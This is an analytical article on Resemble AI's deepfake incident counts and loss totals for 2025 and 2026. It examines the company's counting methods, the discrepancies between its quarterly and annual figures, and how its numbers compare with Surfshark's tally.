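# Resemble AI's deepfake incident reports and loss totals since 2025

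## What Resemble AI is and how it counts deepfake incidents

Resemble AI is a software company in Mountain View, California, that sells tools for detecting deepfakes. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI to pass for real, usually of a real person. Since April 2025 the company has also published counts of deepfake incidents and totals of the money people lost in them. Each incident is one event in which, according to public reporting, someone made or used a deepfake. The counts therefore start from news articles, and their meaning depends largely on how the company turns those articles into a number, a process it has described only in part.

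Zohaib Ahmed and Saqib Muhammad founded Resemble AI in 2019. According to the company's *Building AI that stops AI misuse*, they wanted to fix a bottleneck in video games, where studios shipped faster than actors could record. They turned to synthetic speech, including voice cloning, which uses AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample. The Forge, a business incubator at McMaster University where the founders spent most of 2019, described an early product called Resemble Clone that needed about three minutes of audio.

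Resemble AI added a detector for fake audio in July 2023, Ahmed (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Zohaib Ahmed, CEO and Founder of Resemble AI*. By December 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) covered its Detect-3B Omni model, the company was also competing in image detection. Resemble AI still sold both voice creation and deepfake detection in May 2026, when its site menu listed them together. That August, Ahmed (2026) announced in *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection* that the company had stopped taking new customers for voice generation. Existing customers keep their service, and the open voice models remain free to use. The company that counts deepfake incidents now mainly sells deepfake detection.

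### The publications

Resemble AI was tracking incidents well before it began publishing quarterly reports. In his Senate testimony, Ahmed mentioned weekly "Deepfake Incident Reports", which the company had been posting on its blog since autumn 2023 and offering to journalists.

Resemble AI began its quarterly series on 16 April 2025 with a web page titled *Q1 2025 AI Deepfake Security Report* (2025). The report itself is Magnus Solberg's *Q1 2025 Deepfake Incident Report* (2025). Solberg works on products for detecting synthetic media. Resemble AI's *Q2 2025 AI Deepfake Security Report* (2025) followed on 16 July. The third report has October 2025 on its cover, but its web page, Resemble AI's *Q3 2025 AI Deepfake Security Report* (2025), is dated 9 November. Neither of the later reports names an author.

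Resemble AI does not appear to have issued a quarterly report for the fourth quarter of 2025 or for any quarter of 2026. It covered all of 2025 in an annual report, *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026), published on 20 March 2026. It had released a report on the first half of 2026 by mid-August of that year.

Two other publications are ongoing. The Deepfake Watchlist is a weekly commentary on a handful of recent cases rather than a count of incidents. Plushcap's *The Deepfake Watchlist*, an entry in an index of company blogs, shows an issue for the week of 20 April 2026, and Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) was still appearing on 20 August. The other publication is a public database whose totals change as the company adds entries. By October 2026 it was called Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*. Agentic AI, the new term in the title, means software that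 carries out tasks on its own, but every entry at that point still concerned synthetic media.

### From news story to incident

Resemble AI draws its incident database from published news articles, which its press release *Deepfakes Were an Enterprise Tech Problem; Now They Are Everyone’s Problem* (2026) calls "global media coverage". By that description, an attack that the company's own detector catches at a customer's office, or a complaint in a police file, enters the count only if someone writes about it publicly.

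Members of the public can submit incidents by entering the web address of a public article in a form on the database page. Resemble AI asks people not to upload private media, sexual content or personal information, and says it will check each submission before it appears.

Each incident then gets a set of labels. One is the attack type, and all the entries so far fall under six:

- brand and reputation, which covers fake endorsements, impersonation and defamation;
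- political disinformation;
- consumer fraud;
- corporate fraud;
- non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent;
- child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Other labels record the medium (video, image, audio or text) and the impact, from minimal to critical. The database also estimates "reach", the potential audience of the news coverage rather than the number of people who saw the deepfake.

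The labels "target" and "victim" are also easy to confuse. The target is the person or organisation whose likeness or voice the deepfake imitates, and the victim is whoever suffers the harm. Voronoi (2026), a data graphics site, explained the distinction in its summary of the annual report. If a fraudster uses a fake video of a film star to empty a pensioner's bank account, the film star is the target and the pensioner is the victim. The case would fall under celebrities in a count by target, but under private individuals in a count by victim.

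Resemble AI has changed how it labels incidents since 2025. In its *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025), one incident could belong to several categories, and the percentages add up to far more than 100. In the live database, the counts for the six attack types add up to the total number of incidents, so each incident apparently gets only one type. A category's share in an old report therefore can't be compared with its share in the database, even where the names match.

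Resemble AI then deduplicates the news stories, merging those that describe the same event so that it counts once. For 2025 the company reduced 3,253 stories to 1,567 incidents, or about two stories per incident. The stories were spread very unevenly, since Resemble AI found that 81% of the incidents were each covered by only one outlet.

Finally, the company records any documented loss, meaning money that a news story says was lost in the incident. Most stories don't include a figure, and when they do, it can depend on which story the compiler reads. For example, Solberg put the loss of a French woman who believed she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt at $1.2 million. One quarter later, Resemble AI's *Q2 2025 Deepfake Incident Report* (2025) gave €830,000 for the same case, which it converted to about $850,000.

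### One scam, counted four ways

An invented case shows how much merging and dating reports can affect the figures. In April 2024, a bookkeeper takes a call in what sounds like her employer's voice and wires $2 million to a fraudster. The employer is the target, and the firm that loses the money is the victim. Nobody outside the firm hears of it until March 2025, when police arrest a suspect and two newspapers run the story. In May 2025, a television station covers the first court hearing. The 2024 loss has then appeared in three news stories across two quarters of 2025.

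| Counting rule | Incidents, Q1 2025 | Incidents, Q2 2025 | Loss in the 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every story | 2 | 1 | $6 million |
| Merge stories within each quarter only | 1 | 1 | $4 million |
| Merge all stories, date by first coverage | 1 | 0 | $2 million |
| Merge all stories, date by the event | 0 | 0 | nothing; it belongs to 2024 |

A compiler could also mix these rules, dating the incident by its first coverage and the loss by the day of the transfer. The 2025 totals would then include the incident but not the loss.

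The annual report merges stories across the year, which rules out the first two rows if the merging worked. Its public page does not show which of the other two applies, but one finding in the press release suggests that the count includes old events. Resemble AI wrote that the average corporate incident stayed in the news for 3.5 years. An event from 2025 could have been in the news for fifteen months at most when the report came out. Either the company calculated that average from a wider set of cases, or its 2025 incidents include events that began years earlier.

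The doubt is larger for the quarterly reports, because the same events appear in more than one of them. The Brad Pitt scam is in the first report's timeline under 14 January 2025 and in the second report as the leading example of romance fraud. The deception had lasted more than 18 months, so most of the payments presumably fell before 2025. A fake video of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, which played on screens at the US housing department on 24 February, is in the first report and among the key findings of the second. A European police operation against AI-generated abuse images, with 273 suspects in 19 countries, is in the first report under March and in the third under July. This does not prove that the company counted any case twice, since it may well have repeated some only as vivid examples. But the reports don't indicate which of the cases they describe are included in their counts.

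### What Resemble AI has not disclosed

The company emails the annual report's full methodology and ten more pages of data to readers who fill in a form. Its public pages and the three quarterly documents contain no rule for what counts as an incident.

The quarterly timelines of "major deepfake incidents" suggest that the rule for inclusion was loose, at least in 2025. Solberg included a flight attendant's discrimination suit against Delta Airlines, in an entry that doesn't mention AI. The second report's timeline includes a court brief with nearly thirty defective citations, which a lawyer had produced with a chatbot. This was a misuse of AI, but nobody's face or voice was faked. The third includes a picture of a flooded television studio that served as a warning about such pictures. Some entries concern legal aftermath, such as the first item for January 2025, the prison sentence of a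 man who had made fake pornography of his former wife and three other women. The weekly Watchlist, Ahmed (2026), *The Deepfake Watchlist*, handles this better because it marks each case as an "attack" or a "response" and puts prosecutions under "response". It is not clear from the database's page whether it makes the same separation.

The company has not openly published an error rate either. Whoever compiles the incidents could estimate one by having two people independently label the same sample of stories, then reporting how often they disagree about the labels and about which stories describe the same event.

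"Verified" is the company's own word, and SecurityBrief UK's *Resemble AI launches deepfake detector & threat report* (2026) attributed it to the company. It could mean that somebody tested the media and found it synthetic, or only that somebody confirmed that the article exists and describes a deepfake. The company does not say who did the verifying. The weekly reports of 2023 used the company's detector, according to Ahmed's testimony, and the Watchlist still discusses visual flaws in some images. Many fraud cases can hardly be tested this way, because a phone call usually leaves no recording. The third quarterly report includes a woman in Hyderabad who lost 1.97 lakh rupees (197,000) after hearing what she took for a relative's voice, and it counts as a clone because investigators believe it was one. Four in five incidents each rest on a single outlet's report, so "verified" cannot generally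 mean that a second newsroom confirmed the story.

Resemble AI also describes the incidents as "peer-reviewed" on the annual report's download page. In scholarship, that term means independent experts examined the work before publication. The company names no reviewers or journal on the page, so readers can't check the claim there.

### Two biases of counting from the press

Any count of this kind has two biases that better documentation would not remove. The more obvious is that it misses incidents nobody reports. All three quarterly reports end with the caveat that "many incidents likely remain unreported" and that the true scope may be larger.

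The count can misstate the mix of incidents as well as their number, because celebrities make news and embarrassed companies keep quiet. In the half-year report for 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*, Resemble AI found just 15 cases of corporate fraud, 14 of them reported by only one publication each, and suggested that firms hide successful attacks from regulators and investors. Solberg similarly said that the low numbers for Africa, South America and Australia may reflect how much gets reported there rather than how much happens.

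The other bias affects measured growth. If N incidents happen in a period, outlets report a share p of them, and the compiler finds a share s of those reported, then the count is N × p × s, leaving aside mistaken entries. If N stays at 10,000 from one period to the next while p rises from 4% to 6% and s from 50% to 80%, the count rises 140%, from 200 to 480, solely because of changes in reporting and searching.

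Both shares may have risen. Newsrooms have taken more interest in deepfakes, and new laws produce court cases for them to cover. The first federal charges under the Take It Down Act, a US law against non-consensual intimate images, came in May 2026. Resemble AI's submission form brings in articles that its staff might have missed, and searching in more languages would do the same. The company's caveat covers only undercounting. If it missed the same fraction of incidents every quarter, its totals would be too low but its growth rates would be right. If that fraction changes, the growth rates are wrong too, and the reports give no estimate of it for any quarter.

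## The three quarterly reports of 2025

Resemble AI reported 163 deepfake incidents in the first quarter of 2025, 487 in the second and 2,031 in the third, a twelvefold rise in half a year. It put losses from deepfakes at more than $200 million in the first quarter and $347.2 million in the second. These figures are hard to compare because the company changed its categories between reports and some of its numbers contradict each other.

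### First quarter: 163 incidents

In the *Q1 2025 Deepfake Incident Report*, Solberg analysed 163 incidents "between January and April 2025", but later in the report he twice gave the number as "over 170". The report came out on 16 April, so he may have added some April cases while writing it.

NCII was the most common purpose, at 32% of incidents, followed by financial fraud at 23% and political manipulation at 14%. Other misinformation made up 13%, impersonation and identity theft 10%, and all other purposes, such as bullying and corporate sabotage, 8%. The shares add to 100%, so Solberg apparently assigned each incident a single purpose.

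That makes some incidents hard to classify, because a fake sexual video of a politician is both NCII and political, and most romance scams involve both fraud and impersonation. In his timeline of 20 major incidents, Solberg labelled a pornographic deepfake of the Northern Irish politician Cara Hunter "political". He labelled two frauds "disinformation". In one, a retired lecturer in Edinburgh lost £17,000 to a fictitious woman, and in the other, a fake Elon Musk persuaded a woman to hand over more than $60,000 in gift cards. If he used the same labels to calculate the percentages, the shares for NCII and fraud are too low.

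Video made up 46% of the incidents, images 32% and audio 22%, although Solberg also found that a third of cases combined several media. North America had 38% of the incidents, Asia 27%, Europe 21% and the rest of the world 14%. Some of his other statistics can hardly have come from news articles. For example, he wrote that 68% of deepfakes are now nearly indistinguishable from genuine media. Establishing that would require showing deepfakes to viewers, and he cited no such test.

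The timeline also has editing errors. An entry for 27 March is titled "Teacher Creates Student Deepfakes", but its text is copied from an earlier entry about a fake fight between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky.

The entry on the Delta flight attendant's lawsuit doesn't mention AI because Solberg left out the one detail that makes the case relevant. According to Ynetnews' *Israeli flight attendant sues Delta, says fired for complaining about workplace antisemitism*, she claims that the airline showed her a deepfake video of herself on a type of plane she had never worked on. She pointed to a pasted-on background and an unnatural-looking hand. Her claim is still an allegation in a pending suit, on which Delta declined to comment directly.

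### Where the $200 million came from

Security Magazine's *Deepfake-enabled fraud caused more than $200 million in losses* (2025) put the loss figure in its headline within a week, but the figure is difficult to trace. Only four of the 20 timeline entries mention a sum of money: an investment scam run from the country of Georgia ($35 million), the Brad Pitt romance scam ($1.2 million), the Musk gift cards and the Edinburgh case. Together they come to about $36 million. The remaining $164 million or more, over four-fifths of the total, is not linked to any case.

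Most of the itemised money also changed hands before 2025. The Georgian figure comes from leaked call-centre files that an international team of journalists analysed. According to European Press Prize's *Scam empire*, which reproduces the investigation, the managers recorded $35.3 million from more than 6,179 "clients" between May 2022 and February 2025. Only two of those 34 months fall in the first quarter of 2025. If the money came in evenly, which it probably didn't, the quarter's share would be about $2 million. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, also dates the case to March 2025 in *Incident 962*, when the *Guardian* reported it, but its editor added a note that the scams began in 2022.

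Deepfakes may not have brought in all of the $35 million. The scammers used both deepfake videos and fictional news reports featuring British celebrities, according to commonspace.eu's summary of the *Guardian*'s findings. The total includes the savings of a retired Swedish journalist who was drawn in by a Facebook advert that looked like a newspaper article about a television host.

The same leak covered a second group of call centres, in Israel and several European countries, which took in $240 million between January 2021 and December 2024. The timeline doesn't mention this operation, but if Solberg had included it, it alone would have pushed his total past $200 million, even though all the money was taken before 2025.

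The $1.2 million for the Brad Pitt scam is probably a currency mistake. National Post's *Scammer uses deepfake images of Brad Pitt to dupe French woman* (2025) put the loss at $1,227,350. The newspaper is Canadian and marked American sums in the same article with "US$", so its plain dollars are presumably Canadian. The loss was about US$855,000, according to Nolan (2025) in *Brad Pitt slams ‘awful’ AI scammers who faked relationship*. The correction barely changes the $36 million. The dates are a bigger problem, because Belgian police's *The "Love Scammers" have already caused millions of euros to be lost* places the fraud between February 2023 and June 2024, which would put none of the loss in 2025.

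### Second quarter: 487 incidents

Resemble AI reported 487 verified incidents for April to June and called this a 41% increase over the first quarter's 345. But the company had previously published a first-quarter figure of 163, which would make the increase 199%. The new report doesn't explain why the first-quarter figure changed.

The company also wrote that attacks were doubling every six months. This fits the 41% quarterly growth, which over two quarters multiplies the count by 1.41 × 1.41, or almost exactly 2. If the count had started at 163, it would have doubled in less than two months. The company also claimed that incidents rose 312% from the second quarter of 2024, which implies about 118 incidents in that quarter, but none of the three reports includes that count.

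Another number, 226, has two meanings in the report. On a summary page, 487 is the number of major incidents that the press reported, and 226 is the number involving non-consensual pornography. Two pages later, 226 is the number of major reported incidents, and the figure for non-consensual pornography is "more than 35". The choice makes a large difference:

- 226 out of 487 would put NCII at 46% of incidents, well above the 32% of the first quarter.
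- 35 out of 487 would put it at 7%.
- 35 out of 226 would put it at 15%.

So a reader can't tell whether the share of sexual deepfakes rose or fell.

Late additions might explain why the first-quarter count grew to 345, since articles about those months kept appearing. Another possible explanation is that Resemble AI counted news stories as incidents. Its later recount of 2025 found about two stories per incident, which is close to the ratios of 345 to 163 (2.1) and 487 to 226 (2.2). If 345 and 487 are counts of stories, and 163 and 226 are counts of incidents, then incidents rose by 39% between the two quarters, close to the 41% the company announced. This second explanation is a guess from two ratios, and it contradicts the company's description of the 487 as verified incidents.

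The loss total has even less visible support than the one before it. These are the losses in named cases:

| Case | Loss as the report has it | When the money was lost |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoCore, a group that used deepfakes to steal cryptocurrency | over $7 million | last quarter of 2024 |
| Romance scams by Hong Kong syndicates | over HK$34 million (about US$4.4 million) | no date |
| Brad Pitt romance scam | €830,000 (about $850,000) | February 2023 to June 2024 |
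| Accountant in Bengaluru, India | Rs 23.20 lakh ("approximately $280,000") | no date |
| Edinburgh romance scam | £17,000 | no date, but already in the first report |
| Houston businessman | $20,000 | a November, so 2024 at the latest |
| Buyer of worthless "Golden Eagles" coins | $2,500 | no date |

They add up to about $12 million, less than 4% of the $347.2 million. The report also gives "$25-35 million" for corporate losses from single incidents, but Resemble AI named no company or date. Even with the upper figure included, about $300 million remains unexplained.

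The figure for the Indian loss is about ten times too high. An incident record based on The Times of India's *AI scam uses Narayana Murthy deepfake, dupes 79-year-old Bengaluru woman* (2025) converts 35 lakh rupees to about $40,000, and at that rate the accountant's loss of 23.20 lakh was about $27,000. The Houston case, in which criminals cloned a man's voice to instruct his accountant, is real, but the victim says in FOX 26 Houston's *Houston man out $20K; says criminals cloned his voice with AI* that it happened in November.

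On the report's web page, Resemble AI put the heading "$347.2 Million Stolen in Just 3 Months" directly above a sentence about the French woman's loss "over 18 months". If the total includes her loss, which is the company's lead example, it evidently isn't limited to money lost between April and June.

The Edinburgh scam, the Brad Pitt scam and the housing department video carry over from the first report. Other items in the timeline of 20 entries aren't deepfakes, including the American court brief with invented citations, a similar case from Toronto, and a copyright suit by Disney and Universal against the image generator Midjourney. The timeline also includes Chinese state media's AI videos of robots complaining about American tariffs, though presumably few viewers took them for real footage. The text also describes a BBC journalist who used a clone of her own voice to get past the voice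 checks of two British banks, which was a useful test of their security but not an attack.

The incident count is also a poor guide to how many deepfakes were circulating, because one incident can evidently cover a whole campaign. The timeline has a single entry for 73 AI-generated videos about Singapore's election, only 11 of which contained generated or manipulated images of candidates. South Korea's election commission found 388 deepfake videos before the June vote. These would make up most of the quarter's total if counted individually.

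### Third quarter: 2,031 incidents

Resemble AI reported 2,031 incidents for July to September, more than four times the figure for the previous quarter. Other pages show that this is a quarterly total, an average of 677 a month, although a caption on the opening summary page calls it the "highest monthly total recorded to date".

Resemble AI counted 980 corporate incidents (48.3%), 774 involving financial fraud (38.1%), 482 political incidents (23.7%) and 331 involving minors (16.3%), while 48.7% of incidents targeted celebrities and public figures. The categories overlap. These five shares add up to 175%, so the average incident had at least 1.75 labels, not counting the categories for NCII, entertainment and state-sponsored deepfakes in the report's bar chart.

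This makes the corporate figure hard to interpret. Resemble AI described the 980 incidents as targeting businesses and listed methods such as impersonating executives on video calls, posing as suppliers and applying for remote jobs using a fake face, but it didn't say how many incidents used each method. A fake celebrity advert that misuses a company's logo could count as celebrity, corporate and fraud at once. Without a published rule for classifying such cases, outsiders can't tell how many of the 980 were attacks on a firm's staff or money.

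The third report devotes a page to a method it calls the "WhatsApp-Zoom kill chain". The attacker messages an employee on WhatsApp, posing as a known executive, and asks for an urgent video meeting about something confidential. On the call, the attacker uses a live deepfake of the executive to persuade the employee to approve a payment or grant access, and the company finds out only after the damage is done. Resemble AI wrote that this pattern emerged in the third quarter, but its second report includes a case from 14 April in which a fake chief financial officer contacted a finance director on WhatsApp, set up a Zoom call and got the money. The third report has no count of such attacks, so it is unclear whether they became more common.

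The 331 incidents involving minors include CSAM, bullying with deepfakes and attacks on schools, although the caption beside the large "331" could easily be misread to mean that all of them were CSAM. The second report had at least 15 incidents of CSAM alone, so comparing that number with 331 doesn't give a growth rate. The 331 figure also depends on how Resemble AI grouped similar events. For example, one timeline entry covers boys in seven US states who made fake nude images of female classmates, which could count as one incident or as seven or more.

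Direct financial losses occurred in 385 incidents, about half of the fraud cases and 19% of all incidents. Resemble AI had led with dollar totals twice before but published none in this report. The individual sums in the report range from $70 in gift cards, which a man in Ohio sent to a fake version of the singer Jelly Roll, to a $35 million transfer. Resemble AI listed that transfer in the same entry as a hack of the airline Qantas, but didn't name the company that lost the money or say when it happened.

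The finding that women are targets 4.5 times as often as men comes from 45 incidents with female targets and 10 with male targets. The accompanying chart lists these as 34.6% and 7.7%, which implies that it covers 130 incidents, or 6% of the quarter's total. Half of the 130 did not target a person. Even if the 55 incidents with a single male or female target were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of women to men would run from about 2 to 1 to 9 to 1.

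The incidents in the gender count don't look like a random sample. On the next page, Resemble AI listed the public figures who appeared most often, led by Will Smith with 24 incidents, Barack Obama with 15, Donald Trump with 13 and Marco Rubio with 10. LeBron James has 6. Smith alone has more than twice as many incidents as all the men in the gender count. The two women on the list, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Taylor Swift, have 12 between them. These figures show that Resemble AI took the ratio from a different, much smaller set of incidents than the 2,031, and the report doesn't explain how it chose them. Because the list leaves out schoolgirls and other private victims, it isn't evidence that men are targeted more often overall.

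The third report's timeline has only 12 entries, fewer than either of the others, although the incident count had grown so much. The first timeline listed 20 of 163 incidents, or about one in eight, while the third listed one in 169. Some of the 12 are also marginal. In one, the Westbrook police department used ChatGPT to add its logo to a photograph of seized drugs, accidentally altered the evidence in the picture, and later apologised.

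### Trends across the three reports

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline count | 163 | 487 | 2,031 |
| Other totals for the same quarter | "over 170"; later 345 | 226 | none |
| Rise from the previous headline count | – | 199% (company: 41%) | 317% |
| Reported losses | over $200 million | $347.2 million | no total |
| Losses in named cases | about $36 million | about $12 million | not comparable |
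| NCII | 32% | 226 or "more than 35" incidents | no number in the text |
| Political incidents | 14% | over 60 | 482 (23.7%) |
| Overlapping categories | apparently not | unclear | yes |

The two loss totals would mean a 74% rise in one quarter. The named cases can't support that increase because they cover only a small part of either total and much of the money was lost before 2025.

Changes in the kinds of deepfake are also hard to establish. Political incidents were 14% of the total in the first quarter. In the second quarter they were 12% or 27%, depending on whether the total was 487 or 226, and in the third they were 23.7% under a system that let one incident count several times. Solberg wrote that the most disturbing growth was in attacks on private citizens, but he gave no earlier figure for comparison.

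The finding about women is more consistent. In the second quarter, Resemble AI wrote that 84% of deepfake attempts targeted women or girls, and the third-quarter counts of 45 and 10 incidents give 82%. The company did not say how many attempts the 84% was based on, and the 82% is based on only 55 incidents. A large majority of female targets is plausible because sexual deepfakes are so prominent, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

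If 487 is the correct figure for the second quarter, the count of incidents rose by between 41% and 199% from the first quarter, depending on whether the first-quarter figure is 163, 170 or 345. The rise to 2,031 in the third quarter is larger than any of these, but it could reflect wider searching or looser counting as well as more deepfakes. The 1,567 incidents in Resemble AI's annual report, which covers all of 2025, are fewer than the company had published for the third quarter alone.

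## The annual recount and how it compares with other tallies

Resemble AI doesn't explain on its public pages why its annual report counts only 1,567 incidents for 2025 when it had reported 2,031 for the third quarter alone. The annual loss total of $1.28 billion is also questionable, because about half of it comes from one case and the published components add up to more than the total.

Resemble AI merged 3,253 stories into 1,567 incidents. About 1,270 of these incidents came from a single outlet, and only 54 had five or more sources. If each source is one story, those 54 incidents account for between 1,000 and 1,500 stories, so in a tally of stories they would count about as much as all the single-outlet incidents combined.

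Fraud made up 330 incidents (289 against consumers and 41 against companies), and NCII and CSAM another 311. The remaining 59% presumably fall under brand and reputation or political disinformation. According to Manufacturing.net's summary, *Deepfake Threat Report*, 46% of the audio deepfakes were made for financial fraud, 51% of the videos to attack someone's reputation, and 43% of the images as NCII or CSAM.

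Resemble AI put the combined reach of this coverage at 296.4 billion, "roughly 37 times the global internet population". That comparison implies eight billion internet users, nearly everyone alive. The reach figure also adds up the audiences of different outlets, so it counts the same readers many times.

### Why one quarter exceeds the whole year

The third-quarter report most likely counted news stories, used looser rules about what qualifies, or did both. This is an inference, and it contradicts the report's description of the 2,031 as "unique incidents".

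The story explanation fits the arithmetic reasonably well. At the year's average of about 2.1 stories per incident, the third quarter's 2,031 stories would correspond to roughly 980 incidents, leaving about 590 for the other nine months. The company's figures for the first three quarters (345, 487 and 2,031) add up to 2,863, also within the year's total of 3,253 stories. But that leaves only 390 stories for the fourth quarter, a fall of four-fifths from the third. *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026), a study by the cybersecurity company Surfshark that draws partly on Resemble AI's database, shows no sign of such a fall. It places 319 of the year's 970 incidents, about a third, in the fourth quarter.

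Looser rules could explain some of the rest. Resemble AI's third-quarter timeline included AI-generated imitation autobiographies of sports figures sold on Amazon, which a stricter compiler would leave out because they involve no faked face or voice. After merging and checking reports, Surfshark found only 651 incidents in the first nine months of 2025, so its tally excludes most of what Resemble AI counted in the third quarter.

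In a press release announcing a funding round on 8 December 2025, Resemble AI (2025) gave a third set of numbers for the year, with 363 business or corporate incidents (4.6%) and 488 financial incidents and scams (6.1%). Dividing each number by its percentage, and allowing for rounding, shows that the company must have used a total between about 7,935 and 7,978. That is five times the annual count and more than twice the number of news stories behind that count. The total could be a count of articles before any merging, or of labels if one incident can have several, but the company called the items incidents.

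| | Third-quarter report | December press release | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July to September | 2025 so far | all of 2025 |
| Total | 2,031 | about 7,950 (implied) | 1,567 |
| Corporate | 980 | 363 | 41 (fraud only) |
| Fraud | 774 | 488 | 330 |
| Political | 482 | 656 | not on the public page |
| Incidents with losses | 385 | – | about 61 with a figure |
| Sexual content or minors | 331 involving minors | – | 311 NCII or CSAM |

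Some of these rows compare different things. The 41 in the annual report are corporate frauds, whereas the 980 in the third quarter also included smears against brands and fake product defects, which would now be classified under brand and reputation. The 331 incidents involving minors weren't limited to sexual content.

Definitions can't explain every discrepancy, though. The press release and the third-quarter report both refer to "business/corporate" incidents, yet the company found 980 in three months and then 363 in more than eleven months. Similarly, unless the unit of counting changed, a year with 330 frauds can't include a quarter with 385 incidents involving direct losses, even if most of the victims never named a sum.

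### The $1.28 billion

The annual report's public page lists losses of $74.9 million for corporate fraud and $1.34 billion for consumer fraud. Their sum, about $1.41 billion, is $135 million more than the headline total. Cases counted in both categories can't explain the gap, because they could account for at most $74.9 million, the entire corporate figure. Resemble AI labelled the same two sums "total verified financial damage" in an earlier version of the page, which had the same mismatch.

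Resemble AI found no reported damage in 71% of the corporate frauds and 83% of the consumer frauds, so the loss total is based on about 61 incidents (12 corporate and 49 consumer). The largest consumer case, at $700 million, is 55% of the headline total and 49% of the sum of the two categories. The largest corporate case, at $35 million, is 47% of the corporate losses.

The company's public page doesn't name either case. The best candidate for the $700 million is a network of fake cryptocurrency platforms that European police broke up in late 2025. Eurojust's *Decisive actions against cryptocurrency scammers earning over EUR 600 million* (2025) put victims' losses at more than €600 million. Europol, the EU's police agency, later said a network had laundered more than €700 million. It was apparently the same one, since both agencies described nine arrests across Cyprus, Germany and Spain.

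Either figure could have been reported as $700 million. Brave New Coin's *European Authorities Dismantle €700 Million Cryptocurrency Fraud Network* (2025) converted €700 million to $815 million, and at that rate Eurojust's €600 million is almost exactly $700 million. Or a compiler could have relied on TechRadar's *Europol takes down crypto and laundering network worth 700 million*, which gives Europol's sum with a dollar sign. But no source connects the network to Resemble AI's entry, so the match is a guess.

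If the guess is right, it is doubtful how much of the money belongs in a total for deepfakes. Albanian Daily News' detailed account of the operation, *International Takedown of Cryptocurrency Fraud Network Laundering over EUR 700 Million*, mentions deepfake videos once, as a common feature of fraudulent adverts in recent years, and gives no estimate of how many victims saw one. Stahie (2025), in *€700 million Crypto Scam Using Deepfakes Dismantled in Europe*, went further, writing that the network had inflicted €700 million in damages and used deepfakes to trick its victims. Brave New Coin described the police as "seizing" the €700 million, although the bank balances, cryptocurrency and cash they seized in October came to about €1.5 million.

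The $35 million corporate case may have happened well before 2025. The sum matches the transfer listed with the Qantas hack in the third-quarter timeline. An undated article, CyberShack's *Vishing (AI voice cloning) is the latest deep-fake scam*, pairs the same two cases in similar words and adds that the fraudsters impersonated a company director to a branch manager. Those details match a January 2020 fraud reported in Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* and Gizmodo's *Bank Robbers in the Middle East Reportedly ‘Cloned’ Someone’s Voice*. Police in the United Arab Emirates investigated that fraud, and it became public through a US court filing. CyberShack gives no date for the transfer, so a compiler could easily mistake it for a recent one.

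The transfer in the third-quarter report is very probably the 2020 case. It may also be the largest corporate loss in the annual report, but that is less certain because only the amount matches. The Georgian call centres also took $35 million, but from private investors. If the largest corporate loss is the 2020 case, nearly half of the corporate losses reported for 2025 occurred in 2020.

### What one large case does to a total

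Without the $700 million case, the sum of the two fraud categories falls from $1.41 billion to about $715 million, and the average loss among incidents with a loss figure falls from $23 million to about $12 million. If the entry is Europol's €700 million with the wrong currency sign, converting it correctly would add $115 million, more than the report's total for corporate fraud.

The $700 million case distorts growth figures even more. If 2026 were identical to 2025 except that no case of this size occurred, reported losses would halve, and readers might conclude that deepfake fraud was declining. The case can also inflate a forecast. Resemble AI projected losses of $5.8 billion for 2026 by multiplying the 2025 total by 4.5, according to the Manufacturing.net summary. More than $3 billion of that projection comes from the $700 million case.

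The live database allows an early check on the $5.8 billion forecast for 2026. In early October 2026, it listed about 2,400 incidents from 4,800 news reports, with $1.9 billion in direct losses from 185 of the incidents. If $1.28 billion of this belongs to 2025, at most about $600 million is left for 2026, roughly a tenth of the forecast with most of the year gone. Late reports will raise the total, but reaching the forecast would take several more cases of record size.

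The database also suggests that the count for 2025 has changed again. Its six attack types add up to 2,418 incidents. Its weekly chart shows 318 of these from 6 July 2026 onwards, and the company's half-year report counted 821 for January to June. That leaves fewer than 1,280 incidents before 2026, though the annual report counted 1,567 for 2025 alone. Unless Resemble AI has lowered its half-year count instead, it has merged, redated or removed nearly 300 of the 2025 incidents since March.

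The count of corporate fraud cases, by contrast, has risen. The company reported 41 cases for 2025 and 15 for the first half of 2026, but the database has 202. The extra 146 cases are too many to have come from the 318 incidents of all kinds since early July, and the database seems to contain few incidents from before late 2024. The company has probably widened the category or moved older cases into it.

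### Surfshark's count

Surfshark combined Resemble AI's database with the AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor. It found 970 incidents and $2.52 billion in losses for 2025, which is 38% fewer incidents than in Resemble AI's annual report but nearly twice the headline loss. Three lists together can't contain fewer events than one of them, so Surfshark must have merged or rejected several hundred of Resemble AI's cases. It counted only incidents involving synthetic video, images or audio, but excluding text explains little of the difference because text makes up only 5% of Resemble AI's database.

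In Surfshark's data, growth slowed sharply in 2026. Incidents were 47% above the previous year's level in the first quarter, 23% in the second and 3% in the third. Some of the slowdown may disappear, because the study came out on 10 November and databases often add incidents months late. Resemble AI's live page, by contrast, shows a 101% rise over the past 365 days. Surfshark has 1,128 incidents for the four quarters to September 2026 and 651 for the first three quarters of 2025, so its year-on-year growth is at most 73%, even assuming no incidents in the last quarter of 2024.

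Whether losses rose or fell depends on which quarters are compared. Surfshark reported a 55% rise, from $1.44 billion in the four quarters to September 2025 to $2.24 billion in the next four. But $1.26 billion of the later total came from the last quarter of 2025. Losses in the first three quarters of the year fell 23%, from about $1.26 billion in 2025 to $972 million in 2026.

Surfshark has also heavily revised its past figures. Its first version, *Deepfake fraud caused financial losses nearing $900 million*, used only the AI Incident Database and Resemble AI. IT-Online reported the second set of results and, in a later article, the third.

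| Surfshark's version | Incidents, 2024 | Incidents, 2025 | Losses, 2024 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 150 | 580 (first half) | $359 million | $410 million (first half) |
| October 2025 | – | – | nearly $400 million | about $1 billion (to date) |
| Early 2026 | – | – | $360 million | $1.1 billion |
| November 2026 | 399 | 970 | $335 million | $2.52 billion |

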